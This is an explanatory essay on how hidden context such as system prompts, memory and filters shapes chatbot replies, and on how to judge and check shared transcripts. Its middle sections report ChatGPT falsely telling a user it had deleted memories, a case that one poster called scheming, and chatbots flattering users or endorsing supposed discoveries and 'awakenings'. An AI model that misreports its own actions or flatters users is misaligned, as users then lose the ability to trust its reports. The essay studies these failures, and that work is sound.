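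*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the web apps and APIs of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sensitive prompts, including ones about hate speech. According to Klem and Peters, it found stronger moderation in the apps. A moderation filter could make an app look safer than the API even if the model would have written the same reply in both.

The two studies also use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Kirgis and colleagues mostly meant open praise, and the small difference they found between GPT-4o's scores in the app and through the API could be chance. A reply can avoid praise and still soften its criticism or accept a one-sided story, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point.

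Hidden layers can also cancel each other out. Suppose an app's system prompt makes a model side with the user in 12 more conversations out of 100, while a safety filter prevents 10 such replies. The app and the API would differ by only two percentage points, even though both layers had large effects. GPT-5's similar scores in ChatGPT and through the API are therefore not evidence that hidden context had no influence.

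The studies also kept out different parts of the hidden context:

| Study | Accounts | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Angelina Wang and colleagues | 800 users' own accounts | Users' own settings, which the main text doesn't report |
| Fedorinina and colleagues | 15 users' own accounts | Apps with memory features |
| Kirgis and colleagues | New ChatGPT Plus accounts | Temporary chats |
| Jennifer Wang and colleagues | New Enterprise and paid individual accounts | Off |
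| Klem and Peters | No details of the accounts | Fresh chats, with no statement on memory |

None of the five studies compares the same accounts with memory on and off. Kirgis's and Jennifer Wang's teams found that apps can differ from the API without personal memory, but memory may increase or reduce the difference for an individual user.

### Whether the app and the API ran the same model

All these comparisons are harder to interpret because researchers don't know whether the app and the API use the same weights. They can only match the name in the app to the closest name in the company's documentation. Jennifer Wang and colleagues call this a central limitation, because some of the gap they measured could come from differences between two versions of a model.

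OpenAI comes closest to promising that the app and the API use the same model. It describes the GPT-5 endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT. But "currently" means that OpenAI can change which version the endpoint points to, and the reversal between August and October suggests that it did, or that it changed something else behind the endpoint. Kirgis and colleagues add that two copies of one model can still differ in their later training, their filters, or the numerical precision of their weights. They also sent their API requests through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers, and they couldn't inspect that step.

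Similar scores wouldn't prove that the models were identical either, since two models can get the same share of answers right but miss different questions. Outsiders could learn more if companies offered an endpoint that reproduced the app's whole request and let researchers remove one part at a time. xAI ran this kind of test on its own system after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for endpoints that match the app as closely as possible. Angelina Wang and colleagues ask for anonymised or synthetic user profiles, which would let researchers add realistic personal context to such tests.

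## What a shared conversation supports and how to check it

Someone who posts a conversation with a chatbot may be claiming that the reply occurred, that the app tends to reply that way, or that the underlying model does. A genuine transcript can establish that a reply occurred. The two broader claims also depend on other replies, most of which nobody would think to post.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

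| Claim | The baker's version | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This reply occurred | "ChatGPT told me to sign the lease" | A shared link or another record that is hard to fake |
| This app tends to reply this way | "ChatGPT tells people to sign leases" | Replies from many accounts with their usual settings, including the dull ones |
| This model tends to reply this way | "The model behind ChatGPT is reckless about money" | Replies from the same model with different hidden context, preferably alongside another model's |

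Users can easily go from showing that a model said something false to claiming that it meant to deceive them. In *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, d_el_ez (2025) described asking ChatGPT to clear its memories. The app showed a memory update, and ChatGPT said the memories were gone. It then gave 11 examples of things it might remember about a user, and seven of them matched d_el_ez's stored memories. The settings page showed that ChatGPT had not deleted anything. d_el_ez concluded that ChatGPT was probably scheming, meaning that it misled the user on purpose to keep the information, and that such scheming should not reach hundreds of millions of people.

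If this account is accurate, the settings page proves that ChatGPT's report was false. The seven matches are harder to judge. If each example had a 30% chance of fitting this user by chance, independently of the others, there would be seven or more matches about 2% of the time. If the examples were general enough that each had a 50% chance, there would be seven or more matches 27% of the time.

Commenters offered explanations that don't involve scheming. ChatGPT might have tried to delete the memories and failed without detecting it, or it might have interpreted "memories" differently from the user. It might also have said it had no memories and then continued as an assistant without memories normally would. One commenter wrote that it was hard to choose between explanations without the chat log. Another pointed out that ChatGPT had two memory settings and that a clean test required turning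 both off.

d_el_ez tried again with saved memories on and chat history off. ChatGPT again claimed to have no memories, but it mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which was close to the truth. After d_el_ez turned memory off and on again, ChatGPT behaved as if it really had none. d_el_ez suspected a delay in applying the settings, which is plausible because OpenAI now warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that ChatGPT gave one user a false report. It is weak evidence of scheming, and it can't show how often ChatGPT gave such reports to other people.

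### The odds that a memory was involved

A reader who can't see an account's memory can still estimate how likely it is to have mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the people who post about their theories have a relevant memory. The model praises the theory in 40% of chats with such a memory and 5% of chats without one. The share of these replies that come from accounts with the memory is:

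P(memory | praise) = (0.70 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.28 ÷ 0.295 ≈ 95%

Some people with the memory would have received praise without it, so the memory caused less than 95% of the praise. If the memory never prevents praise, it caused 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245 of the 0.295, or about 83%.

The result depends heavily on the 70% figure for posters with a relevant memory. If only 10% had one, the share would be 47%. A high proportion is plausible among people who believe a chatbot has helped them make a discovery. According to *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a common feature of such cases is that the chatbot confirmed the supposed discovery either in a discussion of more than eight turns or with memory or personalisation on. But the post gives no survey figures.

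People also tend to post only striking replies. If everyone who receives praise is equally likely to post it, the 95% stays the same. But readers don't see the 70.5% of chats in which the model didn't praise the theory, so they can't work out the 40% or the 5% from the posts. Selective posting can also make a very rare reply look common. If a reply appeared in one chat in 10,000 and a million people asked the question, about 100 would get that reply. If half of them posted it, readers would see 50 similar screenshots.

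Retrying also lowers the 95% figure. If each person tries five times and posts any praise they get, 92% of people with the memory and 23% of those without it will have something to post. About 71% of all the posters could then share a flattering reply, compared with 29.5% if each had asked once. Of those with a flattering reply to share, 90% would have the memory.

Users who remember telling ChatGPT about a theory may also find its praise less surprising and not think it worth posting. If users whose accounts lacked the memory were four times as likely to post the praise they received, the share of posts from accounts with the memory would be 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 4 × 0.015), or 82%. Hidden context would still be involved in most of these invented cases, but nobody could work out the real figures from the posts alone.

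### Whether hidden context excuses the model

For some claims, hidden context does not excuse a model's output, because a prompt can only bring out what the model is able to do. If a model writes working instructions for making a poison, it has that ability whatever the user put in the settings, and the ability may be what matters.

It means much less that a model can express a particular opinion or flatter a user. *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* describes asking ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, whether the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. ChatGPT called this a widely discredited conspiracy theory. In a new chat, the user asked why some people believed it, then whether any of their reasons were plausible. After more questions of this kind, ChatGPT described a fully planned inside job as "Unproven, but not *impossible*". When the user brought up the investigations that blamed al-Qaeda,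 ChatGPT agreed with those too. The model could take either side, so a screenshot of it taking one side would be weak evidence of what it usually does.

What readers usually want to know is how easily a model produces a certain reply. That can depend on a combination of model and context, as in these invented rates of telling a baker to sign a lease:

| | No note in memory | Note that the baker has always wanted a shop |
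|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

The note adds 55 percentage points for Model A and 5 for Model B. Statisticians call this 50-point difference an interaction. The critic is right that Model A has a weakness that Model B mostly lacks, but someone who tested both models without the note would find no difference between them.

Because the model and the note interact, there is also no single way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a reader wants to explain the 55-point difference between Model A with the note (60%) and Model B without it (5%). If the reader switches from Model B to Model A before adding the note, the model accounts for none of the difference and the note for all 55 points. If the note is added first, it accounts for 5 points and the model for 50. It is more useful to conclude that notes of this kind easily sway Model A, because that describes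 the model and specifies the context.

Real models differ in this way. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile affected Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than GPT 5.1.

Visible text can affect different models differently too. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing sums of money would feel. When each sum appeared in its own prompt, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 both rated gains more intensely than equal losses. When all the sums appeared together, the difference disappeared for gpt-5-nano, while kimi-k2.5 rated losses more intensely. In a second task about share prices, showing the amounts together made the difference disappear for both models, so the reversal may be specific to the first task. A tester who used only separate prompts could have mistaken the more intense ratings for gains for a fixed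 trait.

Some writers doubt that a model has any behaviour apart from a context. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, explains this by starting with base models, which have only learned to continue text. Given the words "chili recipe", a base model might write a recipe or continue with "chowder recipe, corn recipe", as if listing search results. Further training gets the model to reply reliably as a particular character, the assistant. The post recommends the blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the void* on this subject and describes AIs as "fundamentally chameleonic roleplaying machines".

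A forum user commenting on *An eccentric exercise in Spirituality & Rationality* similarly writes that "my ChatGPT's 'self' is not your ChatGPT's 'self'" because these characters develop as people use them. In 2024 Willison recommended thinking of a language model as a stateless function that takes in text and predicts what should come next.

These writers are right that a probability such as P(reply | model, context) has no value until someone specifies the context. But a model can still have a tendency across many contexts:

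tendency = Σ w(context) × P(reply | model, context)

Here w is the share of chats in which each context occurs. If 1% of bakers have the note, Model A tells 5.55% of them to sign and Model B 5.05%, so the two models seem alike. If 70% have it, the rates are 43.5% and 8.5%. Anyone who claims that a model "tends to" do something is assuming some mix of contexts, even if they don't state it.

Some regularities don't come from the assistant character. Marks and Vollberg also found stronger ratings for gains in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that assistant training didn't create this pattern. They treat the finding as preliminary because it comes from one base model in an earlier dataset.

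A different view is that only the deployed product matters. ChatGPT's weights, system prompt, memory and filters together shape the replies people receive, and users can't access the weights alone. On this view, because the company chose or built all these parts, it is still responsible for a bad reply even if the system prompt may be at fault rather than the weights. For example, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on retired instructions, but the instructions were its own. Angelina Wang and her co-authors were also concerned about studying models apart from their use, so they collected replies from people's own accounts.

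The product view is better for deciding whether an app is safe to release to the public. It is less helpful to a developer who will use the model with a different system prompt and no memory, or to an engineer deciding whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model. It also doesn't make the company fully responsible for a reply that a user set up through custom instructions, though it is reasonable to expect the company to limit what those instructions can do.

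Even a claim about the product needs more detail than the product's name. From October 2026, ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while the Free and Go plans used GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The "Pro" reasoning option used a third model, GPT-6 Astra. "ChatGPT told me to sign" could therefore refer to a response from any of these three models.

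### Checks and their limits

Testers can learn more by repeating a question with some of the hidden context removed, added or changed, though each check leaves some explanations open.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | Memory, custom instructions and plugins if set to "Unpersonalized"; none of these if set to "Personalized" | System prompt, search, limited safety information |
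| Memory and custom instructions off | Most personal text, once the change takes effect | System prompt, search, other personal settings |
| Fresh account | The old account's chats, notes, settings and connected apps | System prompt, location, company experiments |
| Search off | Newly retrieved web pages | What the model learned in training, uploaded files, memory |
| Repeated runs | Much of the uncertainty due to random sampling | Anything that affects every run |
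| API rerun | The app's system prompt, memory and most of its tools | The wording of the question, and the weights if the versions match |
| Another model | The original weights, and often the original app | The wording of the question |
| Suspected context restored | Doubt about whether that text can produce the reply | Doubt about whether it was there the first time |

How much hidden context a temporary chat excludes depends on its date. An older OpenAI help page states that temporary chats didn't use memories but still followed custom instructions. A temporary chat from that period could have included the baker's custom instruction, "Be decisive". When OpenAI let users choose whether to personalise temporary chats on 27 August 2026, the default was to leave out both memories and custom instructions, according to Zahn.

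Users can save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one. If memory is on, OpenAI may then use the saved chat to personalise later replies. If a tester saves the first run, it could therefore influence the second.

Claude's incognito chats don't use its memory, but Claude can still access custom styles and personal preferences in them, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Anthropic had promised "a clean slate" when it announced the feature. In the newest version of the app, incognito chats also open in the previous chat experience, where Claude can't create files or run code, so an incognito chat can differ from a regular one in its tools as well as its memory.

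Claude users can instead turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message, which also stops Claude from searching past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* notes that a crossed-out memory icon appears beside the title of such a chat on the web and in the desktop app. A poster can include the icon in a screenshot as evidence that memory was off. A missing icon doesn't prove that memory was on, because the option isn't available when memory is off for the whole account.

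Turning memory off across an account can be slow or incomplete. On ChatGPT accounts with separate controls, turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but turning off chat history leaves saved memories on. OpenAI schedules the information it drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days. A tester should at least start a new chat after changing the settings, and using a new account avoids most of this uncertainty.

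A fresh account can introduce a new confound, though. A Plus subscriber who opened a free account in late October 2026 would have switched from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna. If the praise disappeared, the missing memory or the different model could explain it. The new account needs the same plan and model as the old one.

Two accounts also help in judging replies that seem to reveal something personal. In 2024 people shared a prompt that asked ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves. *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (Willison, 2024) compared the seemingly deep replies to horoscopes that drew on memory. Two users could test this by reading both of their replies without knowing whose was whose. If each found the other's reply as accurate as their own, the replies probably contained little insight into either person.

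Turning search off matters most when people have already written about the behaviour online, though it may change the system prompt as well.

Repeated runs are more useful when the tester chooses the number in advance. If the praise appears in 40% of chats with a memory and 5% without, 20 runs of each will usually reveal the difference. The chance of seeing the praise in at least four of 20 replies is about 98% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower one. Never seeing it is less conclusive, because praise that appears in none of 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Each run needs a fresh chat, but if memory is on, the app may still carry information from one run into the next.

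If a reply also appears through the API with no system prompt, the app's hidden context wasn't necessary for it. If it doesn't appear, the tester can't tell which part of that context mattered, and adding a leaked prompt doesn't reliably reproduce the app. The tester can also put the baker's question to other companies' models. If several models give the same advice, the wording of her question is a likely cause, but if they disagree, the reason could be the weights, the system prompts or chance.

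Adding the suspected context is the most direct test of a particular explanation. Suppose that in 2 of 20 runs from a clean account, the model tells the baker to sign. With a saved note about her dream of owning a shop, it does so in 13 of 20 runs, and with an unrelated note of the same length, in 3 of 20. These results would be strong evidence that the note about her dream can produce the advice, but they wouldn't show that the original request included it.

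To find out what an account has stored, users can try a prompt that Anthropic wrote for people moving to Claude from another assistant. As quoted by Willison, it asks the assistant to list "every memory you have stored about me", including instructions about tone and format, to use the user's own words where possible, and to confirm whether the list is complete. Because the answer is the model's own report, users should compare it with the memory shown in their settings. Claude's data export also includes all memory data, though the memory may have changed since the chat took place.

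If restoring a custom instruction doesn't reproduce the reply, the instruction could still have contributed to the original. Clark and colleagues found that GPT-5 Chat often broke complicated instructions. One Reddit user had asked for short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to the rest, and the model followed this instruction only some of the time.

### Advice on awakenings and breakthroughs

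These checks matter most to people who believe a chatbot has become conscious or confirmed a major discovery. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* is for people whose chatbot has, for example, chosen a name (often "Nova") and told them they awakened it. It argues that models are very good at inferring what a user wants from small clues in the wording. One Reddit user, who had a psychotic episode after talking to a chatbot, later recognised that they had been "asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses".

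The explanation is plausible, but the author acknowledges that nobody can fully read what happens inside a model. In a reply to a commenter, the author adds that models may or may not be conscious, but almost certainly don't become conscious through special conversations with particular users.

Someone who wants to test such an awakening has to decide what result would count against it. In *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)*, a longtime LessWrong user who suspected an awakening wrote, "I can’t actually find a test that falsifies the hypothesis anymore". A modest test is to ask the same model neutral questions from several fresh accounts. If "Nova" never appeared, the character would seem to depend on the first account's history. That would count against the claim that the underlying model had permanently changed, though it wouldn't settle whether the model is conscious.

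To check a supposed discovery, eggsyntax recommends that the user test it on a leading model they haven't used for the project, preferably in a fresh account. The user attaches a document with the main claims and evidence and asks for a careful critique. The suggested prompt doesn't mention who wrote the document, because models often validate work that users present as their own. eggsyntax also advises against showing a negative verdict to the original chatbot, because it may explain the verdict away.

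People should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. A commenter suggested considering the model's specific criticisms instead. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details, and that without some commitment it is very easy to dismiss an unwelcome answer. The suggestions are compatible, since a person can commit to taking a negative verdict seriously and still examine the reasons for it.

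The two LessWrong posts differ on how far to trust a chatbot as a critic. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* calls a chatbot's judgements of quality "pretty much fake" and warns that asking it to be "brutally honest" makes it attack everything. eggsyntax's prompt could also bias a chatbot toward criticism, because it mentions people who have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it became sycophantic too readily.

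Running the same prompt on a sound paper that the model is unlikely to have seen would help resolve this. Suppose the critic rejects 95% of bad projects and 90% of good ones. A reader who starts at even odds should then be only 51% confident that a rejected project is bad. If the critic rejects just 20% of good projects, the reader should be 83% confident.

Earlier turns need checking too. The post about 9/11 recommends asking a single neutral question and leaving out where the claim came from. In the post's example, ChatGPT was given part of its own conspiratorial answer in a new chat and asked to evaluate it critically. It replied that the text gave too little weight to mainstream evidence. A commenter on the post points out that memory can carry the same framing into the next chat, so opening a new one may not be enough.

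None of these tests can show that a theory is true. For that, eggsyntax recommends turning the theory into a specific prediction, recording what result would refute it, and then running the experiment. Anyone who publishes the theory should link to the new model's critique and invite readers to repeat it.

### What to include when sharing a transcript

A poster doesn't need to run every check. The most useful details are ones that only the poster knows, such as the number of attempts. Readers may have to take these on trust, but they can rerun a clearly described test themselves. People can summarise private notes instead of publishing them, for example by writing "memory includes my business plans". A useful disclosure covers:

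- The app, subscription, model name and reasoning setting, with the date and time of the chat.
- A shared link to the whole conversation, or a clear note of what the poster left out.
- Whether memory, chat history, custom instructions, a personality setting or a project was active, with any relevant text.
- Any files, connected apps or web searches the model used.
- The number of attempts, including regenerated replies, and how many gave a similar answer.
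- The checks the poster tried and all their results, including those that didn't reproduce the reply.
- Whether the poster is making a claim about this reply, the app or the model.
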